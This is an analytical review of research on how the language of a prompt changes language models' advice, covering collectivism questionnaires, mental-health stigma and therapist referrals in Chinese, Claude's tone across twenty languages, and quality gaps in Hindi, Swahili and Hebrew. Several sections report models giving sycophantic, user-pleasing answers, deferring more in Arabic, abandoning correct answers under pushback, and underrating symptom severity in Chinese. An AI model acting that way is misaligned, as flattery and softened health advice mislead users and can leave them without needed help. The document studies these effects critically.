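Xu and Hu showed that the models' stigma scores are higher and their severity grades lower in Chinese, but not that one causes the other. Jia and colleagues asked only about a therapist, so a low score doesn't show what the friend would suggest instead. "Let's talk to your parents" would be interdependent advice, whereas "get some rest" might just be a failure to notice a problem. Asking the models how likely they were to suggest family support would have helped distinguish the two.

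### What depressed people in China do

Fewer referrals in Chinese match how people in China seek help. Cui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Help-Seeking Behaviors and Related Factors in Chinese Patients With Major Depressive Disorder*, analysed interviews from 2011–12 with 439 people in Tianjin who had had major depression at some point. Only 28.2% had ever sought any help for their mental health, and 8.2% had gone to a mental health service. Of those who sought help, 56.5% turned first to relatives, friends, colleagues or neighbours.

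*Prevalence, role impairment, and mental health service utilization of depressive disorders* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013–15 national survey in which 9.5% of adults with a depressive disorder had received treatment in the past year. It lists stigma, distress that shows up as physical symptoms, and a shortage of services among the barriers for older people.

These figures describe what people do, which can differ from what they think is best. Cui and colleagues also asked people to rate how helpful each source of help was. Of those who had never turned to relatives, 51% rated them as unhelpful, while 42% of those who had never used a specialised clinic in a psychiatric hospital rated it as unhelpful. So people who stay away from clinics don't necessarily have more faith in their families. Family support may still be worth suggesting, since 92% of those who had tried it found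 it at least possibly helpful.

Models could reasonably move their advice on marriage or careers towards what speakers of a language believe. But a treatment rate of 9.5% is a poor target for health advice, because it partly reflects shame and a lack of doctors. If a model recommended treatment at that rate, those barriers would also limit who it advised to get help.

### Cultural fit and worse advice

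A model can adapt how it offers help to a user writing in Chinese, but its advice gets worse if it rates the same symptoms as less serious because of the language. It might ask about sleep and appetite before mood, suggest a discreet way to see a therapist, or propose that a relative come along. It should also name services that exist where the user lives. Models don't do this reliably even in English, where *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found many replies to people in crisis that were generic or unsuited to their location.

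By this standard, Xu and Hu's results on moderate and severe posts are clearer evidence of harm than Jia and colleagues' ratings. The posts have severity labels, and the Chinese grades were further below those labels than the English grades were. Nobody knows the right score for Jia and colleagues' two sentences about tiredness and concentration, which could equally describe a student before exams. An 81% inclination to recommend a therapist may be too high, in which case the Chinese answers were better. Jia and colleagues say it is unclear whether the smaller differences they found would matter in practice.

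A real bias would pose the greatest risk to people who are already hesitant about therapy. Someone whose family calls therapy shameful may ask an assistant for a second opinion, and lukewarm advice would confirm the family's view. The language of a question is also weak evidence of how the user feels about therapy. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a school-based mental health literacy intervention* cites a study in which mainland Chinese were less willing to seek counselling than people in Hong Kong or Chinese Australians.

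Too much cultural sensitivity can also do harm. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm disabled", to English posts by people in distress. Several of the six models then more often blamed the distress on hardship connected with that identity, often in otherwise warm replies, though the posts gave no reason to. The models' recognition of suicide risk and mentions of crisis services changed little on average.

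Goel and colleagues didn't vary the language, but a model could make the same mistake when the language changes. If someone writes in Chinese that they are always tired, the model might reply kindly about family expectations and losing face, whereas a doctor would ask how long they had been tired.

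## The dispute over whether Chinese prompts make models more interdependent

The best-known evidence that Chinese prompts make models more interdependent comes mostly from psychological questionnaires. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour, gave two models the same tests in English and Chinese and found more interdependent answers in Chinese. A reply a few months later, *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025), used its own versions of the tests on eight newer models and found almost no difference between the languages. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the reply hardly tested interdependence.

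### Seven tests on GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5

Lu and colleagues used gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. For every measure, they collected 100 answers in English and 100 in Chinese. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) adds that the researchers reset the model each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

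Four of the seven tests measured social orientation, meaning how independent or interdependent the answers were. Three used standard collectivism scales, with statements such as "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties". The fourth was the circles task, which used pairs of circles ranging from completely separate to almost entirely overlapping. When prompted in Chinese, both models gave more group-minded ratings and chose circles with more overlap.

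The other three tests measured cognitive style. Psychologists distinguish analytic thinking, which considers a thing by itself and applies formal logic, from holistic thinking, which pays more attention to context. The models' answers were more holistic in Chinese:

- They attributed people's behaviour more to the situation and less to personality.
- They more often rejected conclusions that were valid but absurd. One argument ran that everything made of plants is healthy and cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy.
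- They thought change more likely, for example that two kindergarteners who fight will become lovers as adults.

These differences match earlier findings about East Asians and Westerners, but they have little to do with family duty. A model can attribute a colleague's lateness to traffic and still advise an eldest child to take a job abroad. Only the social orientation tests directly address whether a model puts the individual or the group first.

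#### How large the shift was

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". That conventionally means a d of about 0.5 to 0.8 or more, several times the average of 0.10 that Oyserman and Lee found for language priming in people. But repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, which makes d larger, as it did with Jia and colleagues' therapist ratings.

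This matters even more if Sun and Wang are right that Lu and colleagues set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one, so a hundred runs of one question give nearly identical answers. The number of different questions is then a better guide to how much evidence there is than the number of runs, and Sun and Wang count only 4 to 12 questions per task.

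The wording of those few questions could also matter a lot. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, six models rated humans above AI on emotional perceptiveness by an average of 0.435 in English, but showed practically no preference in Chinese. However, the Chinese phrase, shàn jiě rén yì, is closer to "considerate of others", so the models may have been answering a different question. A collectivism scale could easily have the same problem. Chinese has several words for "group", and one of them, jítǐ, also has an approving political sense, "the collective". Lu and colleagues didn't release their test items, so other researchers can't check which words they used.

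Sun and Wang also raise the possibility that the models were trained on the tests. Published scales are probably in the training data, along with papers describing how Chinese and American people answer them. A model given a scale in Chinese could then reproduce a published finding without giving different advice to someone who writes in Chinese about their parents. According to Sun and Wang, only the test about explaining behaviour used unpublished material. That test is the least vulnerable to this objection, but it doesn't measure interdependence.

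### Which slogan should the insurer use?

To see whether the difference had practical consequences, Lu and colleagues asked the models to recommend advertising slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. One insurance slogan was "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." The other was "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." MIT Sloan reports that GPT favoured the first in English and the second in Chinese.

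This is the closest the study comes to advice, but the advice is about what will appeal to customers, not about a personal decision such as whether a wife should give up her career. A marketing consultant who got the question in Chinese would probably assume that the customers were Chinese, and might recommend the family slogan because they expected it to sell, whatever their own views on family duty.

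Naming the customers would help separate the two explanations. The request could state, in both languages, that the insurer sells only to English speakers in Canada. If GPT still preferred the family slogan when asked in Chinese, a guess about the market could hardly be the reason.

Even if the slogan result only reflects a guess about the audience, a wrong guess could cause problems. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang points out that many people in Singapore and Malaysia use English, while most English training data comes from individualist countries such as the United States. She worries that these users will gradually absorb individualist values from AI. The study didn't test whether they do, but it is plausible that they get individualist answers, since a model often can't distinguish a Singaporean's English question from an American's.

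#### Telling the model to be Chinese

Lu and colleagues also added a persona to the English prompts: "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more interdependent and holistic, and closely resembled the models' answers in Chinese. Lu and colleagues describe this part of the work as exploratory.

Asking a question in Chinese may work like a weaker form of the same instruction, by suggesting that a Chinese person is involved. This may not hold for advice, however. On Won and Hu's interpersonal questions, using Chinese, Japanese and Korean personas in English reduced confrontational choices only about 55% as much as asking and answering in those languages.

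MIT Sloan suggests that an American company interested in the Chinese market could use such a persona to get more relevant insights. That goes beyond the result, because English answers that resemble a model's own Chinese answers may still differ greatly from what people in China think.

### Eight newer models and many more questions

Sun and Wang accept that the models Lu and colleagues tested answered differently in the two languages, but doubt that two models and a handful of questions are enough to show a general cultural tendency. They tested four American models and four Chinese ones, with 30 to 60 items per language in each of their four main experiments. Because the original items weren't available, they wrote new ones based on the scales and studies that Lu and colleagues cite. Their own items, prompts and results are public.

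The table shows the effect sizes (Cohen's d) from the three experiments that used ratings. Positive numbers mean higher ratings in Chinese, and a dagger marks p-values below 0.05.

| Model | Belief in change | Explaining behaviour | Future of relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | −0.19† | 0.21† |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
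| Kimi K2 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.24† |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20† | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.10 | −0.17† | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.14† | 0.54† | 0.04 |
| All eight | 0.045 | 0.021 | −0.004 |

Most of the effects are tiny. Chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 in 24 separate tests, and there are seven, so the language probably does affect some models. But only two results remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both come from the experiment on explaining behaviour, where Qwen3's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale and GPT-4.1's were 0.18 points lower.

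In the remaining main experiment, the models judged arguments like the one about cigarettes. The average difference between the languages was zero. This result is hard to interpret because the paper reports that only 32% to 47% of the answers were correct. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, and these models are much better than that at simple logic. The figures may instead be the share of "yes" answers.

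Sun and Wang conclude that prompt language alone "is not a reliable driver of cultural orientation". Their experiments did not measure what Lu and colleagues' experiments did, so the conclusion is not a strong objection to the earlier work.

### What the reply could have missed

#### Belief in change isn't collectivism

The belief-in-change experiment is supposed to replace the three collectivism scales. In the example Sun and Wang print, two people are in conflict, and the model rates how likely their relationship is to improve. That is much closer to the question about the fighting kindergarteners than to any statement about sticking with a group. A model could become much more family-minded in Chinese and still give the same odds of a reconciliation.

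The experiment seems able to detect an influence on the answers. Each scenario came in two versions, one with an added reminder that people often grow and change. The reminder changed the ratings by 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, about thirty times the difference of 0.005 between Chinese and English. So the result is decent evidence that these models are about equally optimistic about change in both languages, but it doesn't show whether they are equally collectivist.

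#### The instructions discourage cultural guesses

In their printed instructions, Sun and Wang tell the model to rely only on the scenario and "not make assumptions about unstated details", including cultural background, personality and environmental conditions. If the scenario doesn't give enough information, the model should answer with a neutral 4.

The printed example seems to combine parts of two experiments. It first asks for a number between 0 and 1, then for four ratings from 1 to 7 and a comparison of personal and environmental factors. The later parts fit the experiment on explaining behaviour. Forbidding assumptions would distort the results most there, because it suppresses the tendency being tested, which is to assume that personality or circumstances caused the behaviour when the story leaves the cause open.

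An ordinary request for advice has no such rule. If someone asks in Chinese whether to take a job abroad, the model can infer where they live and what their parents expect, and much of the language effect may come from such inferences. Sun and Wang also tested the prompt without the opening role and found no significant difference, but that version kept the other instructions.

#### Both versions ask for a Chinese person

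According to the paper's summary, the task in the same experiment was to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. In Lu and colleagues' study, nearly the same persona brought the English answers close to the Chinese ones. If Lu and colleagues are right, adding it to both versions should remove most of the difference between them. Both sides would therefore predict a small overall effect like the 0.021 observed.

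The scoring also makes the results hard to interpret. Each scenario came with four statements about internal traits and external pressures, and the paper reports only whether ratings were higher or lower in Chinese. If the average combines both kinds of statement, a model that blamed the person less and the circumstances more could show no change. Qwen3's large effect might then mean only that it agreed more with all the statements when prompted in Chinese.

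#### Only four questions about closeness

The experiment closest to a real replication is a small additional one that used the original picture task with overlapping circles and had only four items. ERNIE 4.5 chose differently in the two languages, as ERNIE 3.5 had, while the other models tested, including GPT-4.1, made the same choices in both.

This is only modest evidence against Lu and colleagues' claim about GPT. Sun and Wang ran their experiments at temperature 0, where a model gives its most likely answer. If a model had a 90% chance of picking a certain pair of circles in English and a 60% chance in Chinese, it would give the same answer in both languages at temperature 0, although ordinary users would notice a difference over many conversations. Sun and Wang themselves thought four items were too few for a statistical test.

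Their models also had to justify each rating, which was meant to encourage more careful answers. But as with Jeripity Venkata's judges, the justification comes after the rating in the printed output format, so it can't improve the rating unless the model also reasons privately beforehand.

#### The journal's answer

Sun and Wang sent their criticisms to Nature Human Behaviour. The journal replied that it didn't believe the criticisms offered "further clarification around the original study" or challenged the study's conclusions enough to meet its criteria. Sun and Wang then published the journal's reply themselves.

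The journal's criticism of the experiments is reasonable, because they don't address the collectivism scales. The complaints about the original study are stronger. Two models and 4 to 12 questions per task are weak evidence for a general claim about AI, and other researchers need the exact wording to test whether the translation affects the results.

Part of the disagreement is about what a "cultural tendency" means. Sun and Wang object to treating models as if they held beliefs, and argue that a tendency can't be intrinsic if one sentence of role-play changes it. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they don't think models have culture as humans do, and that the answers probably reflect patterns in the training text. Which description is right matters little to someone who wants advice, because the default still affects everyone who doesn't think to add a sentence that changes it.

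### GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 reacted differently

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave eight tasks to American and Chinese models in both languages. They ran each combination of model and language 100 times at a temperature of 1, which lets a model's answers vary from run to run. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 did the written tasks, and DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 did the image tasks.

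In the written tasks, the models explained a colleague's lateness, grouped related words, rated feelings, and described an ideal state and a busy scene. The table averages results from GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5. The last column compares the direction of each difference with Hu and colleagues' summary of research on people.

| Measure | Chinese | English | d | Same direction as people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
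| Blaming the individual | 4.68 | 4.74 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Blaming the group | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Pairing things by relationship | 7.10 | 7.04 | 0.03 | No clear difference |
| Wanting excited, energetic feelings | 4.12 | 4.52 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Wanting calm feelings | 4.72 | 4.93 | 0.92 | Reversed |
| Excited words for an ideal state | 0.44 | 1.50 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Calm words for an ideal state | 1.90 | 2.83 | 0.36 | Reversed |
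| Background objects described | 10.06 | 10.90 | 0.36 | Reversed |

The two results on blame support Lu and colleagues, but the differences are only 0.06 and 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Both also come from a single story, whose English and Chinese versions weren't quite equivalent. In the English version, a colleague called "Z" consistently showed up late. The Chinese version calls him Xiao Li, an ordinary Chinese name, and uses a word closer to "often" than "consistently". Someone who is consistently late sounds more to blame than someone who is often late, so the wording alone could explain such small differences.

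#### Two large effects that cancelled out

In the pairing task, a model chose the two most closely related items from a group such as seagull, sky and dog. Pairing the seagull with the sky is a relational choice, and pairing it with the dog is a categorical one. Research on people has found that East Asians make more relational choices.

The almost identical averages of 7.10 and 7.04 suggest that language made no difference. But Hu and colleagues also report that ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the human pattern. GPT-4o's scores follow from the averages:

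Chinese: 2 × 7.10 − 5.30 = 8.90

English: 2 × 7.04 − 6.78 = 7.30

GPT-4o's score was 1.60 higher in Chinese, a shift in the same direction as people's. ERNIE's score was lower in Chinese, by slightly less. Both effects are large, with a d of about 1.3 for GPT-4o and 1.1 for ERNIE. Hu and colleagues emphasise ERNIE's reversal as evidence against cultural priming, but Lu and colleagues would have predicted GPT-4o's result.

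When the models explained the colleague's lateness, ERNIE blamed the individual less in Chinese (d of about 0.7), as Lu and colleagues would expect, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. Each model therefore followed the human pattern on only one of these two tests. Averaging over models can hide effects like these, which is also a reason for caution about Sun and Wang's overall figures.

#### More of everything in English

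The results on feelings fit a cultural explanation less well. Americans tend to value excitement more than Chinese people do, and Chinese people tend to value calm more. But the models rated both kinds of feeling higher in English than in Chinese. ERNIE gave calm feelings the top rating of 5 in every English run.

Hu and colleagues think training models to be helpful assistants has made them enthusiastic about anything pleasant, and that models give longer and more detailed answers in English. They call the resulting mixture "machine culture" because it matches the culture of neither the developers' country nor the question's language. They also cite evidence that models use largely the same internal concepts in different languages, which makes separate Chinese and English mindsets less likely.

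This explanation may be right, but the study doesn't test it. Comparing the same model before and after its training as an assistant would show whether that training caused the enthusiasm. For the ideal-state descriptions, dividing the count of emotional words by answer length would show whether English made the answers more emotional or just longer. Nearly all the excited words came from ERNIE; GPT-4o averaged only 0.06 per answer.

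Hu and colleagues also used only one standard prompt for each task, so a different story or picture might have changed the results. None of their tasks asked whether someone should put their family or group first. Their findings are a good reason to doubt that prompting in Chinese gives a model a complete East Asian outlook, but they don't show whether it makes the model more family-minded.

*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and models interpret words such as "this" and "that", whose meaning depends on where someone is standing. Chinese speakers switched easily between their own viewpoint and another person's, while English speakers found this harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices differed by at most six percentage points between the languages, and the models' answers were generally closer to the English pattern. The test didn't measure values,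 but it shows that a model can write fluent Chinese without picking up every habit of Chinese speakers.

### From questionnaires to advice

Neither later study repeated the collectivism scales, so the shift found in GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 still stands, but current models may not behave the same way. In tests with very few questions, the circles result held up in a newer ERNIE but not in a newer GPT. The results on cognitive style depend heavily on the model and the test.

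Instructions also affect the answers. The English answers changed a lot when Lu and colleagues stated that the speaker lived in China. In Jeripity Venkata's study, country labels also changed the advice more than language did, and Jeripity Venkata calls GPT-5.4's response to them "sycophancy to stated identity". An instruction to ignore culture, on the other hand, might well remove an effect that people would encounter in ordinary use. Researchers who want to know what advice users get should leave out both country labels and instructions to ignore culture.

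Even a solid questionnaire result would be a poor guide to how language changes a model's advice. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant language effect in any of Sun and Wang's experiments. Yet in Won and Hu's study, Claude Opus 4.6 moved away from confrontation more than any other model when it answered in the user's language. These are different versions of Claude, and avoiding confrontation isn't the same as putting the family first. Still, the questionnaire results alone would have suggested that Claude was one of the steadiest models.

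The evidence from Chinese advice is mixed too. In Jeripity Venkata's ten dilemmas, prompting in Chinese made the advice slightly less individualist when the user named no country, and made no difference on average when the user named one. Jia and colleagues found that models were less willing to recommend a therapist when prompted in Chinese, but that doesn't necessarily reflect concern for the family.

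A better test would give the same models both the collectivism scales and dilemmas like the eldest child's, in English and Chinese, at the temperature ordinary users get. Native speakers would need to check the translations. Researchers could then see whether the models whose ratings change most between languages also change their advice most. Eight models would be too few to measure that relationship precisely, but enough to notice if there were almost none.

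## Warmth, local references and answer quality in different languages

Advice can change with the language without giving the family any more priority over the user. A Hindi reply may be kinder than the English one, mention Indian banks, or just be worse. A judge that scores replies only on a scale from collectivist to individualist may count any of these differences as a change in values.

### Claude's tone in twenty languages

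Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) uses a sample of 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising them on whether to take a new job. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of the twenty most common languages on Claude.ai. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

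The researchers used Sonnet 4.6 to label whether each of 339 values, such as warmth and accuracy, was present in Claude's replies in each conversation. They then compressed these labels into four axes, based on which values tend to appear together or apart. For example, replies with a lot of encouragement stress accuracy less often.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages that leaned furthest each way |
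|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences; responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement; accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking; brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility; results, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

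In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, jokes and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

None of the values that contribute most to these axes concerns family duty or group harmony. The closest is probably "user empowerment", which is at the depth end, where English leans. The axes capture only 15% of the variation, so Claude could be more family-minded in some languages without the axes showing it.

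The differences between models give some idea of scale. Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 leans 0.24 towards caution. With that gap of 0.38, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 60% of the time. Languages differed most on warmth and candor and least on deference and depth, so Arabic may rank first for deference by only a small margin.

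Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions. The Hindi reply might open with praise and the Russian one with a flaw, though both advise against investing. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) draws a distinction that fits this case, between social sycophancy, which need not change the model's judgment, and substantive sycophancy, where the judgment shifts to suit the user.

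The warmth result also fits poorly with Won and Hu's finding that native-language advice was less socially attuned, though their judge read that advice in English translation.

### Different users ask different things

People who write to Claude in Hindi may ask about different topics than people who write in Russian. Suppose Claude is warm in 70% of conversations about grief and 30% of those about business, whatever the language. If half the Hindi conversations and a fifth of the Russian ones are about grief, and the rest are about business, Claude will be warm in 50% of the Hindi conversations and 38% of the Russian ones. This gap comes entirely from the mix of topics, so it disappears when we compare conversations on the same topic.

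Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task and topic to remove differences like this one. It also controlled for the values the user expressed, since a cheerful message tends to get a cheerful reply.

Such controls can miss differences between requests in the same category. One person might describe a first idea for a tea stall, while another pastes in a plan for investors and asks Claude to find its flaws. Both want feedback on a business plan, but they would get different replies in any language. People who write to Claude in Hindi may also differ from the many Indians who write to it in English, in ways that the labels don't cover.

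The labels could also be biased if Sonnet 4.6 classifies ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth. According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

Asking one question in several languages avoids most of this, because the user's situation is identical each time, but perhaps nobody would have asked the translated question. In a small test of this kind, described in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) wrote 15 questions, some of them requests for advice, and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times per language.

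Most of the answers were very similar across languages. In every language, the models told a woman whose husband had hit her that it wasn't her fault. One exception involved a user who wanted to join a protest against new labour laws, though their sister thought it was dangerous. In English, DeepSeek told the user that they were informing their sister of a decision, not asking her permission. In Chinese, it also tried to talk the user out of going and suggested petitions instead.

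Political caution seems to explain the Chinese answer from DeepSeek's model better than concern for family does, since ChatGPT also gave advice in Chinese on protesting. But a judge could easily score DeepSeek's answer as more family-minded, because it comes closer to the sister's view.

Piper also warns against mistaking random variation for cultural differences. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT picked good manners and hard work in Chinese, and tolerance in English. This fits common assumptions about Chinese values, but DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first in Chinese.

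### Pleasing the user isn't siding with the family

Claude's deference in Arabic is to the user, who may want the opposite of what their parents want, so it is different from respect for parents.

Suppose the eldest child with the job offer abroad asks for advice, saying either that they long to go or that they can't bear to leave their parents. A deferential model advises them to go in the first case and to stay in the second. A family-minded model advises them in both cases to settle the parents' care before deciding. An individualist model treats the decision as the child's own in both cases, but can still warn that it is a mistake.

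Asking both versions in each language would separate deference from orientation. These invented scores use the judges' scale, where higher means more individualist:

| Language | Longing to go | Can't bear to leave | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Arabic | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The averages are equal, so the orientation hasn't changed, but the Arabic advice follows the user's wishes twice as closely. A researcher who used only the first version would report that Arabic makes advice more individualist, and would report the opposite after using only the second. Most of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas resemble the first version, so a language that made a model more deferential would have raised its scores and could have hidden a shift towards the family.

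Deference can also damage relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people became 28% less willing to repair a conflict after reading a sycophantic model's replies in a hypothetical chat, and 10% less willing after a live chat with one. Deference also varies between model versions. Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in Opus 4.7's relationship guidance as in Opus 4.6's.

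#### More agreement in Arabic

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) tested three older models in six languages on the same 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt attributed an opinion to "one of my friends" and asked for the model's own stance. GPT-4o then classified the response as agreement, disagreement or neutrality.

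| Model | Agreed, English | Agreed, Arabic | Disagreed, English | Disagreed, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 73 | 14 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 160 | 39 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 | 126 | 219 | 195 |

All three models agreed far more often in Arabic than in English. Claude also disagreed far more often, because it stayed neutral less. When it took a side, it was no more agreeable in Arabic, agreeing 43% of the time compared with 44% in English. GPT-4o mini does look more deferential in Arabic, since the share of its non-neutral answers that agreed rose from 62% to 100%. Gemini's share rose from 15% to 39%.

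Even this may not be deference, because a model could hold different opinions in Arabic, for example about atheism. Presenting each opinion together with its opposite would settle the question, since only a deferential model would agree more with both in Arabic. Gemini's other results are hard to explain by culture, since it agreed with 153 of the opinions in French and 7 in Portuguese.

Some deference may come from a lack of training data. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that six open models assigned to a fixed agreeing reply and to a fixed refusal or neutral disagreement in 38 languages. The agreeing reply received the higher probability more often in languages almost absent from the models' training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in well-covered ones, by 11 to 36 percentage points. A lack of data wouldn't explain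 the Arabic results, because Shah and colleagues class Arabic as a well-covered language.

A model can also give in to an objection because it didn't know the answer in the first place. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separated lack of knowledge from deference by asking factual questions without pressure, then objecting to the answers to see whether the model changed them. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 70% of the time in English but abandoned 64% of its correct answers when challenged. In Japanese it was right 60% of the time and abandoned only 10%. The model deferred less in Japanese, although cultural assumptions or its weaker knowledge in that language might suggest the opposite.

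Requests for advice seldom have a correct answer, but the same procedure would work for them. A researcher could ask a model for advice without revealing what the user wants, and then have the user object to the advice.

### Local references in twenty ordinary questions

Answers can also reflect the language of the question in their local details. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions modelled on real ones that people had put to chatbots, on topics such as day trading, better sleep, job interviews and a vegetarian meal plan. None is about family. All were meant to be free of cultural content, but one is about a house costing "75lacks", a misspelling of the Indian unit lakh (100,000).

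Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Five small or medium-sized open models (Qwen3-14B, Magistral, Sarvam-m and two sizes of Cohere's Aya) then answered each question ten times in English and in each of these languages.

To look for cultural content, Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English and asked a judge to assign each to one of six cultures: English, Chinese, Indian, Brazilian/Portuguese, African or Jewish. The judge picked the culture that matched the original language for most answers, while random guessing would have been right a sixth of the time.

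The language of the question left recognisable traces even in answers about sleep and job interviews, but the judge's instructions don't show what those traces were. They list individualism versus collectivism as one clue, alongside formality, tone, idioms, and references to religion, family or tradition. The judge could label an answer Indian because it built a meal plan around dal or because it advised obeying one's parents. Idioms that survived translation could also reveal an answer's original language, and the judge had no option for an answer with no cultural marks.

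One question is how a 13-year-old can make money from home. If the Hindi answer recommends getting paid through a parent's bank account, the reason might just be that 13-year-olds can't open their own, but a judge might see it as respect for family authority.

Users often need local detail. Someone buying a house in Pune, for example, needs advice about Indian mortgages. But local details can be clichés, and asking in the local language may make this less likely. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that answers were more stereotypical when an English prompt named the culture than when the prompt was in the local language.

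The language of a question can also affect whether the details in the answer are right. Jain and Chopra gave Qwen3-14B more than 750 factual questions about life in 29 regions, and its accuracy on the same country varied significantly with the language. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered accuracy, but accuracy varied less between strings than between languages.

### Worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew

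Jain and Chopra also had Cohere's Command A rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, based on completeness, language, factual accuracy, practical usefulness and risk. All five models scored highest in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Larger and newer models may have smaller gaps between languages.

Command A scored the answers in their original languages, so it might have scored text lower for being in Hindi. To check this, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher when translated into Hindi. Jain and Chopra conclude that the language of the text doesn't affect Command A's scores.

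That conclusion goes too far, but the quality gap does hold up. Suppose each score is the answer's real quality plus a bonus or penalty for the language the judge reads it in. Then the two comparisons are:

originals = (English quality + English bonus) − (Hindi quality + Hindi bonus)

translations = (English quality + Hindi bonus) − (Hindi quality + English bonus)

Adding the results of the two comparisons cancels the bonuses and leaves twice the real difference in quality. Both comparisons favoured the English answers, so those answers must be better, unless translation harmed the Hindi ones more. The judge could still be biased in either direction. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, judges scored Hindi and Hebrew most generously, and tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about a text. If Command A does the same, the real gap is larger than the published one.

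#### How a vague answer can look collectivist

Poor answer quality can lower an individualism score without any change in values. A vague answer, such as "this is a difficult decision, so weigh everything carefully", favours neither the user nor the family, and a judge would probably give it a 3, for balanced. The English answers without a country label in Jeripity Venkata's study averaged 4.23, so vague answers in another language would lower that language's average and make the advice look more collectivist.

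If a quarter of the answers in a language were that vague and the rest matched the English ones, the average would be 0.75 × 4.23 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.92. This drop of 0.31 is larger than most of the drops measured on the ten dilemmas for users who named no country.

This can't explain the Hindi result. The average would fall to 3.15 only if nearly nine in ten Hindi answers were vague, which is hard to believe of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4. English answers to users who said they were from India averaged even lower, at 3.05, which weak Hindi can't explain.

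### Testing the judge with edited answers

A simple way to find out what affects a judge's score is to change one thing in an answer at a time. For the eldest child, the original answer could be "Take the job. Pay for a carer and fly home twice a year."

| Change | Edited answer | What a good judge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer tone | "Your parents are lucky to have you. Take the job, pay for a carer and fly home twice a year." | Give the same score |
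| Local detail | "Take the job. Pay for an attendant in Lucknow and fly home for Holi and Diwali." | Give the same score |
| Lower quality | "This is a big decision, so think about everyone involved." | Say that the answer is too vague to score |
| Family first | "Don't accept until you and your siblings have agreed who will look after your parents." | Give a lower score |

If the judge takes 0.2 off for a warmer tone, a language effect of −0.2 isn't evidence of different values when the model also writes more warmly in that language. The researcher could also translate the edited answers into Hindi to see whether the judge makes the same mistakes there.

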